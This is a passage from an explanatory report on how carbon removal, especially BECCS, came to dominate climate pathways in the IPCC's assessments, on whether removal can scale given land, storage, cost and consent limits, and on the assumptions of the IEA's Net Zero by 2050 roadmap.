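The Swedish and Dutch modellers then joined Obersteiner's group to compare three energy models. In *The feasibility of low CO2 concentration targets and the role of bio-energy*, Azar, Lindgren and colleagues (2010) concluded that techniques such as BECCS greatly improve the chances of reaching about 350 ppm. The air already held nearly 390 ppm by then, so meeting that target meant lowering the concentration, which is much easier in a model that can remove CO2.

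Temperature targets gave a similar result. Azar, Johansson and Mattsson (2013), in *CO2 emission pathways and primary energy supply to 2100*, found that BECCS made otherwise unreachable targets feasible if warming could temporarily exceed them. Without overshoot, BECCS had almost no economic benefit. Over the next 50 years, their cheapest pathway to 1.5 °C with overshoot was almost identical to one that never exceeded 2 °C. In that model, a government could switch from the 2 °C goal to the 1.5 °C goal and change almost nothing for half a century, as long as people then removed enough CO2.

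### RCP2.6

Climate modellers simulate the atmosphere and oceans in detail, using emissions pathways as inputs. Their simulations are too slow to run for hundreds of pathways, and the pathways they were using in the 2000s assumed no climate policy. The IPCC therefore asked researchers for a new set, and experts met in the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout in 2007 to discuss which published pathways to use. The result was four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the extra energy trapped per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the four values range from 2.6 to 8.5 watts.

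For the low end, the organisers could choose from only six published scenarios below 3 watts, which came from three studies. Van Vuuren's team had produced two candidates, a 2.9-watt pathway without negative emissions and a 2.6-watt pathway with them. The meeting did not settle on either. The organisers chose the 2.6-watt pathway after other teams had reproduced it in their own models, which showed that the result was not peculiar to IMAGE. But according to van Vuuren, those teams also added negative emissions to their models, so their agreement was weak evidence that anyone could build BECCS on that scale.

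In RCP2.6, global emissions peak around 2020 and then fall each year by about 4% of their 2000 level. By 2100, net CO2 emissions are about minus 3.7 billion tonnes a year. The modellers said that IMAGE could reach such a low level only with BECCS, and that BECCS depended on high crop yields, little deforestation and public acceptance of CO2 storage.

RCP2.6 became the standard picture of a world that had dealt with climate change. Climate modellers used it to estimate how much ice would melt or how far seas would rise if policy succeeded, and other economic modellers tried to match it. By van Vuuren's account, there were 114 similar scenarios by 2014, the great majority of them with negative emissions. Researchers had selected RCP2.6 because they needed a low example for climate simulations, without judging that governments could or should follow it.

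### The IPCC's 2014 report

The British policy institute Chatham House (2020) traced how the IPCC's treatment of BECCS changed. In 2007 the panel listed it as a possible option, or as a rapid response to abrupt climate change, and warned that detailed analysis was scarce. Its 2011 report on renewable energy gave no estimate of the potential of BECCS. In its 2014 assessment, 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with 2 °C included negative emissions from BECCS or forests. In these scenarios, BECCS removed an average of 12.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100, nearly a third of today's emissions, and as much as 22 billion in some.

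The IPCC noted in the same report that "no such plants have been built and tested at scale", and warned of problems with land, storage and finance. *Negative Emissions Technologies in the New Report on Limiting Global Warming* (2018), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, nevertheless accused the IPCC of having "downplayed" how far the 2 °C scenarios depended on removal. The IPCC had spread its findings on removal over five chapters, so a minister who read only the headline that 2 °C was still achievable could easily miss that the scenarios relied on it.

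Like the count of 90 successful pathways to 1.5 °C, the 87% figure excludes failed runs, many of which had no access to BECCS. It still shows how much modellers had come to depend on carbon removal.

### What would 1.5 °C take?

When governments met in Paris in 2015, modellers had published few 1.5 °C scenarios, and every one that the IPCC had reviewed the year before included BECCS. Small island states and other vulnerable countries had campaigned for a 1.5 °C limit because of the damage they expected at 2 °C. The conference agreed to pursue efforts towards it, and invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on emission pathways that could limit warming to that level.

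The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2016) noted that many pathways to 1.5 °C or 2 °C assumed as much as 1,000 billion tonnes of negative emissions. It warned that the methods might prove infeasible, do unacceptable harm to people and nature at such a scale, or be less effective than hoped, for example because forests burn down or melted ice does not come back.

Modelling teams then ran many new scenarios for the IPCC's 2018 special report. All the pathways that limited warming to 1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot used carbon removal, on the order of 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. That equals 2.5 to 25 years of emissions at today's rate. At about 0.05 °C per 100 billion tonnes, it corresponds to 0.05 to 0.5 °C of warming.

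Hilaire, Minx and colleagues, in *Negative emissions and international climate goals*, collected the report's statements on removal. In the pathways with no or limited overshoot, the yearly amounts were as follows, in billions of tonnes of CO2:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECCS | 0–1 | 0–8 | 0–16 |
| Forests and other land use | 0–5 | 1–11 | 1–5 |

The upper figures for 2050 exceeded the IPCC's own estimates of what was possible, up to 5 billion tonnes for BECCS and 3.6 billion for tree planting. The lower figures mattered as much, because some pathways used no BECCS. The IPCC warned that large-scale removal was unproven and that relying on it was a major risk to the 1.5 °C goal. This warning was much plainer than those of 2014.

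### Four pathways to the same temperature

To show how much the pathways differed, the IPCC picked four and called them P1 to P4. All four end the century at about 1.5 °C. P1, P2 and P3 exceed it slightly or not at all along the way, while P4 exceeds it by more. The report's summary for policymakers gives these figures:

| | Final energy use in 2050, compared with 2010 | CO2 emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | BECCS up to 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Land for energy crops in 2050 (million km²) |
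|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | −32% | −58% | 0 | 0.2 |
| P2 | +2% | −47% | 151 | 0.9 |
| P3 | +21% | −41% | 414 | 2.8 |
| P4 | +44% | +4% | 1,191 | 7.2 |

P4 describes a rich, fast-growing world where people travel a lot, eat plenty of meat and burn large amounts of fossil fuel. Its emissions in 2030 are slightly higher than in 2010, and BECCS later removes the equivalent of about 30 years of today's emissions. According to Chatham House, its energy crops would cover more than twice the area of India, an area equal to about half the world's cropland. P3 is a middle-of-the-road world that reduces emissions mainly by changing how it produces energy and goods. In P2, people move towards healthier diets and less wasteful consumption, countries cooperate more and governments manage land well.

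P1 differs from the other pathways mainly in that people use less energy. In the previous section's simplified model, this means lowering D(t), the energy demand to be met, before running the solver. Living standards still rise, especially in poorer countries, but people get the same services with less energy. They insulate buildings, share electric vehicles, replace several gadgets with one and eat less meat. A smaller energy system needs fewer new wind farms and power lines, so the world can replace fossil fuels sooner. The only carbon removal comes from forests and other land. This is the low-energy route without CCS mentioned earlier, which IIASA's modellers found with a version of the model they had used for P3.

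P1 shows that a model can reach 1.5 °C without BECCS. But it avoids the risk of unproven removal by assuming that world energy use can fall by a third in 40 years while incomes rise, which has never happened either. It also needs emissions to fall by more than half between 2010 and 2030. A government that distrusts BECCS has to decide whether it trusts these assumptions more. If it follows P1, it can at least find out early whether the plan is working, since energy use and emissions are measured every year. With P4, it might not find out until the second half of the century.

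The four pathways come from different models and rest on different assumptions about population, income and technology, so the differences in BECCS have several causes. Avoiding BECCS does not necessarily save land. The IPCC found that pathways without it can use as much bioenergy as those with it, or more, because plant matter also replaces fossil fuels in vehicles and industry.

### The 2022 assessment

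The IPCC's next full assessment, in 2022, included many more scenarios, 97 of which limited warming to 1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot. Some of them made substantial use of direct air capture. According to Curation's *We need carbon removal technologies*, pathways in the report removed up to 780 billion tonnes with BECCS and up to 310 billion with direct air capture by 2100. The article adds these to get about 25 years of emissions, which probably overstates the largest total because the two maximums may come from different pathways. The IPCC's lowest figures were 30 billion tonnes for BECCS and zero for direct air capture.

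Four years of further modelling had not narrowed the range of removal much. The amount still depended heavily on what modellers assumed about energy demand, available technologies and how soon cuts began. The IPCC again presented contrasting pathways, including one with low energy demand and one with extensive removal.

Removal did become more prominent in the IPCC's report, which gave it a whole section, according to E&E News' *Carbon removal ‘unavoidable’ as climate dangers grow*. The IPCC's argument had also shifted towards net zero. American University's *IPCC WGIII Report Affirms the Necessity for CDR to Meet Goals* explains that the world needs removal to balance emissions from sectors that are hard to clean up. This is a stronger case than the one for BECCS in the overshoot pathways, because it holds whatever the discount rate. But it justifies only enough removal to balance the emissions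 that people cannot avoid, not a plan to emit hundreds of billions of tonnes too much and remove them later.

### Did politics shape the models?

Critics and modellers agree on most of these events but disagree about what drove them. In *Navigating the political*, van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022) studied how modellers dealt with the 1.5 °C goal. They described the process as "political calibration", in which modellers kept adjusting their work to be useful to policymakers while trying to keep it scientifically credible. Detlef van Vuuren, whose team had produced RCP2.6, was one of the paper's five authors, so this was partly a modeller's criticism of his own field.

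*Navigating the political* identifies three dilemmas for modellers. The policy process required pathways that they did not always find realistic. They wanted to widen the range of options, but some options seemed politically sensitive. They also wanted to communicate simple storylines without telling governments what to do. P1 to P4 illustrate this third dilemma. Four storylines are far easier to use than a database of scenarios, but whoever selects them influences which futures governments discuss. The study concludes that the models' current role calls their political neutrality into question.

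Other critics focus on the authority of the models. *Geoengineering as Dispossession*, an article in *Science for the People*, a magazine run by politically active scientists, draws on research into how climate science and policy shape each other. It argues that large-scale BECCS received less debate than it would have otherwise because people see model results as objective science. It also says modellers regarded assumptions that would protect food supplies as value judgements that might make their work look less scientific. This is a fair point, since leaving out a limit on energy crops is as much a choice as including one. The article's claim that modellers promoted BECCS without seriously consulting ecologists or bioenergy experts is less convincing for the original idea, because specialists in forests and bioenergy helped write *Managing Climate Risk*. It may be fairer for the period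 after BECCS became one option among many in the models.

Modellers can reply that they were answering governments' question about what 1.5 °C would take, and the chronology partly supports them. The Paris request could not have put removal into the models, because modellers had added BECCS about ten years before the Paris Agreement, in response to new findings about climate sensitivity. By 2013, Azar and colleagues had published the finding that 1.5 °C would involve overshoot and BECCS. But the request did make the goal so strict that most runs needed removal to succeed, and it gave modellers a reason to publish many such runs.

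Modellers could have reported more prominently that 1.5 °C was out of reach in most of their models unless an untested industry became enormous. They could also have explored low energy demand earlier. The modelling team published the low-demand P1 pathway only in 2018, although it required no new science. The amount of removal in the pathways depended on which technologies and ways of life modellers included, as well as on the temperature limit governments chose.

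Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the most important question was what to do in the years up to 2020, given that most scenarios relied on later removal. Governments could follow the pathways and risk the technologies never arriving, or they could cut emissions faster and keep their options open. He added that even the pathways with BECCS were ambitious. Cutting emissions faster and holding removal in reserve would have been close to what Obersteiner and his co-authors proposed in 2001.

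## Can carbon removal reach the scale the pathways assume?

People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air each year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. The most ambitious current pathways require about four times as much by 2050, with a large part of the increase coming from newer methods that supply about a thousandth of today's total.

### Removal in 2026

These counts come from *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), the third edition of an independent scientific assessment. The 2.2 billion tonnes equal about 5% of the CO2 that people emit. Conventional methods account for 99.9% of the removal. Novel methods remove only two million tonnes a year, almost all of it through biochar and BECCS. Direct air capture, which many pathways use heavily late in the century, contributes almost nothing so far.

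For the same assessment, Gidden and colleagues collected pathways that show how much removal the world would need. In their "Highest Ambition" scenarios, every country takes part and cuts emissions as fast as the modellers think feasible. Emission cuts do 84% of the work up to net zero, and removal does the rest. The median amounts of removal are still large:

| Billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Now | 2035 | 2050 |
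|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional removal | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Novel removal | 0.002 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| All removal | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The models' totals for 2050 range from 6.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes.

Governments have pledged about 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, which leaves a gap of 5.2 billion. Companies have announced more than 5 billion tonnes a year by then, but Edwards and colleagues give these announcements little credibility. In recent years companies have built only about 20% of the novel removal capacity they planned.

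### How fast would novel removal have to grow?

Novel removal has been growing by 40% a year, which is about as fast as solar power grew. Three short calculations compare that rate with what the scenarios need:

- Going from 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025 to 0.4 billion in 2035 is a 200-fold increase in ten years. The tenth root of 200 is about 1.7, so novel removal would have to grow by 70% a year.
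- At 40% a year it would grow 29-fold and reach about 0.06 billion tonnes in 2035, a seventh of the amount needed.
- If it kept growing at 40% without a break, it would pass 3.5 billion tonnes in 2047, in time for the 2050 figure.

The scenarios need the fastest growth first. They have about 70 million tonnes of novel removal in 2030, which means doubling every year until then, whereas growth of about 16% a year would be enough after 2035. Existing projects and those under construction add up to 8.4 million tonnes of capacity in 2030, about an eighth of the 70 million. Companies have announced 42 million tonnes for that year, and if they again build a fifth of what they plan, the total would also be 8.4 million.

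Edwards and colleagues describe the growth needed as very fast but not unprecedented. If novel removal grew the way installed solar capacity did from 2004 to 2024, it would reach 1.1 billion tonnes a year by 2045. If it grew the way electric vehicle sales have, it would reach 3.4 billion by 2037. The scenarios need growth between these two rates.

This comparison shows that industries can grow at such rates, but it uses the fastest-growing climate technologies so far, solar panels and electric vehicles, and leaves out the many technologies that never took off. People also buy solar panels because they want electricity, whereas hardly anyone has a use for buried CO2. Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the novel removal credits sold so far, and it recently adjusted the pace of its buying. Unless governments create steadier demand, 40% growth could easily stop long before 2047.

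Modellers have already lowered their assumptions about near-term carbon removal. In the pathways that the IPCC assessed in 2018, BECCS removed up to 1 billion tonnes a year by 2030. In the scenarios of Gidden and colleagues, the median is 0.02 billion in 2030 and 0.25 billion in 2040. Their check for realistic growth excluded one model's Highest Ambition run because of its growth in CCS.

### Land, water and food

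At the end of 2015, Smith, Davis and colleagues calculated in *Biophysical and economic limits to negative CO2 emissions* what it would take to remove 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon (about 12 billion tonnes of CO2) a year by 2100, the typical amount of BECCS in the 2 °C scenarios of the time. Fast-growing energy crops such as willow, poplar and the tall grass miscanthus yield 4.7 to 8.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year, so they would need 380 to 700 million hectares, or 25% to 46% of the world's cropland. Removing the same amount with new forests would take about 970 million hectares.

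If farmers do not irrigate the energy crops, the crops and the capture equipment would also use about 720 cubic kilometres of extra water a year, roughly 3% of the fresh water that people now take for their own use. Irrigation could double agriculture's water withdrawals, according to another study that Smith and colleagues cite. Growing the crops without irrigation would avoid that increase but require around 40% more land, mostly taken from pastures and tropical forests.

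Smith and colleagues calculated what a given amount of removal would use. Deprez, Leadley and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal*, asked how much removal the land could support. They set ceilings by the risk to wildlife, water, soils and food supplies, and compared them with the IPCC's upper estimates of technical potential, all in billion tonnes of CO2 a year:

| | Low risk up to | Medium risk up to | IPCC upper estimate |
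|---|---|---|---|
| BECCS | 0.7–1.2 | 1.4–2.9 | 11.3 |
| Planting forests | 1.3 | 3.8 | 10 |

The ranges for BECCS depend on how efficiently plants turn crops into energy and capture the CO2. Deprez and colleagues treat the upper end of medium risk as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable harm, which BECCS would reach with about 1.5 million square kilometres of energy crops. Using both methods up to the IPCC's upper estimates could take 29 million square kilometres, more than three times the area of the United States, and might leave over 300 million people short of food.

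Of the 1.5 °C pathways with limited overshoot in the IPCC's 2022 database, 82% exceed the BECCS ceiling in 2050 and 94% in 2100. The forest ceiling is exceeded by 39% in 2050 and 45% in 2100. Deprez and colleagues warn against reading these shares as probabilities, since the database is not a random sample. The shares do show that most modelling teams planned without such a ceiling.

The ceilings are uncertain. With the crop yields that Smith and colleagues used, 1.5 million square kilometres would produce enough plant matter to remove between 2.6 and 4.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, before any losses. Deprez and colleagues get a lower number partly because they allow for those losses. *BECCS carbon removal potential constrained by land and ecosystem limits* (Doneva, 2025) reports on a study that put the potential of BECCS lower still, below 0.2 billion tonnes in 2050. The estimates differ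 mainly over new farmland. CarbonCopy's *Net zero's carbon capture game* explains that taking over new land for plantations would destroy forests and other ecosystems that the limits are meant to protect.

Gidden and colleagues asked their modelling teams to protect food supplies and valuable ecosystems, so the Highest Ambition scenarios already reflect some of this criticism. Their median conventional removal in 2050 is still 5.6 billion tonnes. Deprez and colleagues put the medium-risk ceiling for all restoration of forests and other ecosystems combined at 5.1 billion tonnes. The two groups count removal differently, so the comparison is rough, but the scenarios leave little or no margin below that ceiling.

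The amount of land available for carbon removal depends above all on what people eat. By 2100 the Highest Ambition scenarios have between 5.3 and 18 million square kilometres of cropland, compared with about 15 million in 2000. At the low end, farmers would give up nearly two thirds of today's cropland because yields rise and people eat less meat. Gidden and colleagues conclude that changes in farming and diets could allow removal on land without taking food from anyone, and that without these changes removal and food production will compete for land.

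### When BECCS removes nothing

BECCS lowers the amount of CO2 in the air only if the harvested plants grow back. Suppose a power station burns wood and produces 100 tonnes of CO2. It buries 90 tonnes, the other 10 escape, and the vehicles and machines that supply the wood emit another 10.

If new trees replace the old ones, they absorb 100 tonnes of CO2 as they grow, and the air ends up with 80 tonnes less than before. If nobody replants, the company has only moved carbon from a forest into rock, and the air holds 20 tonnes more. In both cases, the power station's records show 90 tonnes stored underground.

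Clearing land for energy crops can delay carbon removal by decades, because it releases carbon before the first harvest. Suppose clearing a hectare of forest releases all 200 tonnes of carbon it holds. With the yields in the previous section, the new crop would need between 23 and 43 years to make up for the loss, so a plantation that replaced forest in 2050 would start to lower CO2 between 2073 and 2093. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the power station captures all the carbon in the crop and that the forest would have stopped growing.

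The clearing can also happen far from the plantation. If landowners switch from wheat to energy crops, the price of wheat rises and someone in another country may clear forest to grow it. For this reason, Smith and colleagues say that more bioenergy would increase emissions from land use unless countries protected forests worldwide. A model that includes such protection assumes that governments will enforce it everywhere.

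Accounting rules make these failures harder to notice. Deprez and colleagues point out that the rules treat bioenergy as carbon neutral even where nobody has recorded the emissions from the harvest. They want governments to close that gap and to limit BECCS to fast-growing crops and to residues such as straw and sawmill waste. Residues need no new land, but they are thinly spread. Removing one tonne of carbon a year would take straw and similar waste from about 0.6 hectares, or forest waste from 1 to 1.7 hectares, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 hectares of energy crops.

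### Space underground

Both BECCS and direct air capture need somewhere to put the CO2. Estimates of the space in sedimentary rock run from about 10,000 to 40,000 billion tonnes, enough for centuries of removal. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), researchers mapped the world's sedimentary basins and took out the places where storage would be too risky. They excluded:

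- rock less than about 1 km or more than 2.5 km down
- sea floor under more than 300 metres of water
- areas with strong earthquakes
- nature reserves and the polar regions
- land within 25 km of towns, where leaking CO2 could pollute groundwater

Their estimate of storage space fell from 11,800 billion tonnes of CO2 to 1,460 billion, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion. If the world used all of that space for CO2 from the air, it could lower the temperature by about 0.7 °C, which matches the earlier rule of 0.05 °C for every 100 billion tonnes. Companies will also want to store CO2 from coal plants, gas plants and cement works, which would leave less space for CO2 from the air.

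The Highest Ambition scenarios store a median of 376 billion tonnes underground by 2100, far below the prudent storage limit. By then they inject about 7.5 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate the remaining prudent storage would last about 145 years. The highest figures across the models are 1,031 billion tonnes stored and 21.5 billion tonnes injected a year. If one model produced both, it would run out of prudent storage about 20 years after 2100.

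The limit of 1,460 billion tonnes depends on judgements about acceptable risk, and allowing deeper drilling and deeper water would raise it most. Modellers have nevertheless begun to use it. *Exceeding prudent limit for geological carbon storage*, from the modellers' own association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, marks a scenario as a matter of high concern if it stores more than 1,460 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100. That check would flag the most extreme pathways, but not one that is just under the limit in 2100 and keeps injecting afterwards.

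For the next few decades, a shortage of proven storage sites matters more than total capacity. Industry estimates put the world's capacity at around 14,000 billion tonnes, but 13,400 billion of that is undiscovered. Only 0.25 billion tonnes is commercially viable today, about five years' worth for the capture plants already running. Each new site needs surveys, wells and permits, and the operator has to keep the carbon dioxide in place. Leakage of more than 0.01% a year could cancel the climate benefit.

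### Energy, money and consent

Direct air capture needs little land but a lot of energy, because CO2 makes up only about 0.04% of the air. Separating a tonne of carbon from air takes a theoretical minimum of 1.8 gigajoules. Smith and colleagues estimated that real plants might need as much as 45 gigajoules, including the energy for everything from the fans to the pumps that push the gas underground. Removing 12 billion tonnes of CO2 a year this way would use about 156 exajoules, or 29% of the world's energy use in 2013. BECCS would supply around 170 exajoules while removing the same amount, which helps explain why modellers preferred it.

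Current scenarios avoid most of this problem by using many methods. In the Highest Ambition runs, all carbon capture and removal uses 0.4% to 3.2% of the world's final energy in 2050. The energy demand of direct air capture therefore matters most if it has to make up for a shortfall in BECCS or forests.

Cost estimates vary even more. Edwards and colleagues found expected costs from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne of CO2, with upper estimates above $200 for most methods. Smith and colleagues put direct air capture at the equivalent of $440 to $570 a tonne, while the WITCH model started from $275. Across six models, the average price of BECCS in 2100 was about $36 a tonne, well below the $100–200 that other researchers expect for 2050. If the prices in the models are too low, the resulting pathways will include too much carbon removal.

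At $200 a tonne, 3.5 billion tonnes of novel removal would cost $700 billion a year, and someone would have to pay for benefits that go to everyone. Joeri Rogelj of IIASA, who led the redesign of the 1.5 °C scenarios described earlier, said in Carbon Brief's *Experts assess the feasibility of negative emissions* that large-scale removal never seems realistic unless governments penalise or strongly discourage CO2 emissions.

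People also have to accept pipelines, plantations and storage sites near their homes. Some European countries ban or tightly restrict underground storage. Few people know much about carbon removal, and Edwards and colleagues say public support will depend on whether projects bring local benefits.

Vaughan and Gough (2016), in *Expert assessment concludes negative emissions scenarios may not deliver*, used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements, to examine the scenarios' assumptions about BECCS. The experts considered the technical assumptions about capturing and storing CO2 realistic. They considered the assumed amount of bioenergy unrealistic, along with the assumptions that the public would support BECCS and that governments would regulate it well enough.

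Expert elicitation collects opinions, and experts can be wrong about what people will accept in 2050. But later work on land limits reached a similar conclusion about bioenergy by a different method. The experts had fewer doubts about the technology than about farmland and politics, which suggests that a successful demonstration plant would resolve less of the uncertainty than it might seem.

### Should a climate plan count on removal?

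In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2 °C. In many of them, later carbon removal was about as large as the whole remaining carbon budget. Many also assumed that BECCS would be widespread by 2030, though only one large demonstration plant existed at the time.

Anderson and Peters's argument resembles the earlier comparison between BECCS in reserve and BECCS in the plan. If removal works, relying on it leads only to a small, temporary overshoot, but if it fails, the world could face warming like the 4 °C that people feared before the Paris Agreement. Poor communities that emitted very little would suffer most. Anderson and Peters therefore called reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They supported research and even deployment, but wanted governments to cut emissions as if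 removal would never work at scale.

A month later Lackner, Aines and colleagues, in *The promise of negative emissions*, a letter with 46 signatories, objected. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), on a campaign group's website, reprints the exchange. The letter's main points were:

- At current rates the world would emit 600 billion tonnes, the low end of the budget that Anderson and Peters gave, in 15 years. The Paris goals were hardly plausible without removal.
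- Nobody had shown that faith in removal caused governments to delay. Countries delay because each hopes that others will do the work.
- Removal needs money but doesn't require people to change how they live, so it may suffer less from this problem.

They compared removal to a life preserver thrown to someone who is drowning. It may not save them, but throwing it is no gamble.

Anderson and Peters replied by comparing governments to someone who lets a person jump into a torrent and promises to rescue them by a method nobody has developed yet. As evidence of delay, they pointed out that fossil fuel use is far lower in scenarios without BECCS than in those with it. This shows that including removal changes the models' results for the early decades, but not that governments respond in the same way, and Lackner and colleagues were right to ask for evidence of that.

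Each comparison fits part of the problem. Removal is the only way to take back CO2 already emitted, and some emissions from farming and industry will continue whatever governments do. The life preserver is the better comparison for both of these, while the torrent better fits emissions that people could still avoid at a reasonable cost. The two sides agreed on developing the technology and disagreed mainly over whether to cut emissions less today because of the CO2 it might remove later.

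The first ten years have given each side some support. Novel carbon removal is still tiny, as Anderson and Peters feared, but keeping to 1.5 °C without removal has also become harder. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson said this would require the world economy to stop emitting CO2 within a decade. That decade has passed, and emissions have risen.

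### Pathways that use less removal

The amount of removal in a pathway also depends on how much energy people use and how quickly they give up fossil fuels. The low-energy pathway P1 uses no BECCS. Deprez and colleagues examined the example pathways from the IPCC's 2022 report. In one built around sustainable development, BECCS and new forests remove 1.7 billion tonnes a year in 2050, and energy crops and new forests cover up to 2.1 million square kilometres. In another, which relies heavily on renewable energy, the figures are 2.6 billion tonnes and up to 4 million square kilometres.

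Both pathways do this with steeper cuts in fossil fuels and lower energy demand. A third example pathway keeps fossil fuels for longer and removes far more CO2 later. Its crops and forests take up 7.2 million square kilometres in 2050 and 13.3 million in 2100, nearly as much as all of today's cropland. Carbon Brief's *Heavy use of CO2 removal would trigger high sustainability risks* reports that the three example pathways with little or no overshoot stay close to the study's risk limits. Another limits warming only to 2 °C and still carries significant risks, so a weaker goal doesn't necessarily protect land.

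Like P1, these pathways depend on rapid change in how people produce and use energy. Their starting points are also out of date, since most older scenarios begin ambitious cuts around 2020 and emissions have grown since then. Gidden and colleagues say that such scenarios now understate both the cuts and the removal the world needs. Every run of their own Highest Ambition scenarios, which start from present emissions, has at least 6.5 billion tonnes of removal in 2050. Part of the difference is in how removal is counted, because these totals include the 2.2 billion tonnes that people already remove.

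In the newer scenarios, the need for removal depends most on residual emissions, those left after all the cuts the model makes. When the median Highest Ambition scenario reaches net zero CO2, the world still emits the equivalent of 15.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, including methane and other gases. Models differ on how far aviation, heavy industry and farming can cut their emissions, and governments have an interest in calling their own emissions unavoidable. Deprez and colleagues note that many rich countries plan for large residual emissions in 2050, and they want a strict international definition of what counts as residual. Each billion tonnes of CO2 that these countries cut reduces the removal needed by about the same amount.

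## What did the IEA's Net Zero by 2050 roadmap assume, and how has it changed?

In May 2021 the IEA published a roadmap for bringing the world's energy system to net zero CO2 emissions by 2050. The roadmap used far less carbon removal than most comparable pathways and made up the difference with faster change in power stations, cars and factories. The IEA has revised the scenario several times since. In the November 2026 version, warming exceeds 1.5 °C for decades and falls back below it only by 2100.

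### How the IEA built the roadmap

The IEA published *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) at the official request of the British government, which held the presidency of COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. The agency described the report as the first comprehensive pathway for the energy sector to net zero by 2050, but it had worked back from climate goals before. In the World Economic Forum's *Back to the future* (2021), one of the people behind the roadmap recalls a goal-led scenario from 2009. The agency began to develop stricter scenarios in 2019, after the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C.

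Timur Gül of the IEA explained the method in the IEA's *A closer look at the modelling behind our global Roadmap* (2021). His colleagues combined the agency's two energy models with a model of land use and a model of air pollution, both from IIASA, and with the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy. The goal was net zero CO2 from energy and industry in 2050, which would give an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Three principles governed the route:

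1. Cost, the maturity of each technology, policy preferences and effects on other social goals decide how much of each technology the world uses.
2. All countries cooperate, and each moves at a pace that suits its stage of development.
3. The change is orderly, so fuel and electricity supplies stay secure and prices do not swing wildly.

The first principle gives modellers more discretion than the cost-minimising models described earlier do. The IEA could limit bioenergy because of its side effects, even where it was cheap. The second principle is as demanding as any technical assumption, because countries had never cooperated on energy to that degree. Gül wrote that nobody should mistake the scenario for "the path" to net zero, because other routes exist and some technologies would do worse than expected and others better.

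### The milestones

The roadmap has more than 400 milestones. These are some of the main ones, most of them from the IEA's *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*, the press release for the report:

- From 2021, nobody invests in new fossil fuel supply projects or decides to build new coal plants without carbon capture.
- By 2030, the world adds 630 gigawatts (GW) of solar power and 390 GW of wind power every year, together about four times the record set in 2020.
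- Until 2030, energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, improves by 4% a year, about three times the average of the previous two decades.
- By 2035, nobody sells new petrol or diesel cars.
- By 2040, electricity generation worldwide has net zero emissions.
- In 2050, BECCS and direct air capture remove 1.9 billion tonnes of CO2.

The first milestone drew the most attention, and it depends on the others. An oil field produces less each year as its pressure falls, even if its owner keeps investing. In the scenario, demand for oil and gas falls so quickly that existing fields can meet it, and new ones become unnecessary once cars, heating and industry have changed. If companies stopped developing fields while drivers kept buying petrol, fuel would become scarce and expensive. Campaigners and oil companies both sometimes leave out this condition when they quote the milestone.

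The roadmap also assumes that the energy people and companies use falls from about 410 exajoules in 2020 to 340 in 2050, while the world economy more than doubles. Each unit of output in 2050 would then need at most about 41% as much energy as in 2020, which requires efficiency to improve by an average of at least 2.9% a year.

In the roadmap, most of the emission cuts before 2030 come from technologies that were already on the market in 2021. In 2050, almost half come from technologies that were then still at the demonstration or prototype stage. The IEA saw the biggest opportunities for innovation in advanced batteries, electrolysers (which use electricity to make hydrogen from water), and direct air capture.

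Some of these technologies were riskier than others. A better battery can go into a car that people already want, while direct air capture also needs someone to pay for it indefinitely. The share of unready technologies also left out some of the plan's risk, because solar panels and wind turbines counted as ready even though the plan required companies to build them about four times as fast. Researchers have since compared such rates with the history of other technologies.

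### Less removal, more of everything else

Gül compared the roadmap with the 90 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report that had at least a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C in 2100. Only 18 of them reached net zero CO2 from energy and industry by 2050. The table compares those 18 with the IEA's scenario in 2050.

| In 2050 | The 18 IPCC scenarios | IEA roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 captured from all sources | Median about 15 billion tonnes | About half that |
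| Removal by BECCS and direct air capture | 3.5–16 billion tonnes | 1.9 billion tonnes |
| Bioenergy | Median 200 exajoules | 100 exajoules |
| Fossil fuels | Median 155 exajoules | 120 exajoules |
| Final energy use | 300–550 exajoules | 340 exajoules |
| Hydrogen and fuels made from it | Median 18 exajoules | 33 exajoules |
| Wind and solar share of electricity | Median 50% | 70% |

The IEA's roadmap relied on less carbon capture and bioenergy than the typical scenario in this group, and on more hydrogen, wind and solar power. It did not expand total cropland for bioenergy and put no energy crops on forested land, so it avoided much of the conflict with food and wildlife described in the previous section. But this required the electricity and hydrogen industries to grow faster than most other modellers had assumed.

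The comparison shows that the IEA chose an unusually strict goal for the energy sector. It is weaker evidence that the agency relied less on carbon removal than modellers generally do. BECCS counts as negative emissions within the energy sector, so a model that uses a lot of it can bring that sector to net zero early. The 18 scenarios that got there by 2050 therefore tend to be those with the most removal.

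The 18 exclude the low-energy pathway P1, which has no BECCS, because its energy and industrial emissions in 2050 are 4.5 billion tonnes above the IEA's. Across all the IPCC's pathways with no or limited overshoot, BECCS removes 0–8 billion tonnes in 2050, so the IEA's 1.9 billion is towards the low end.

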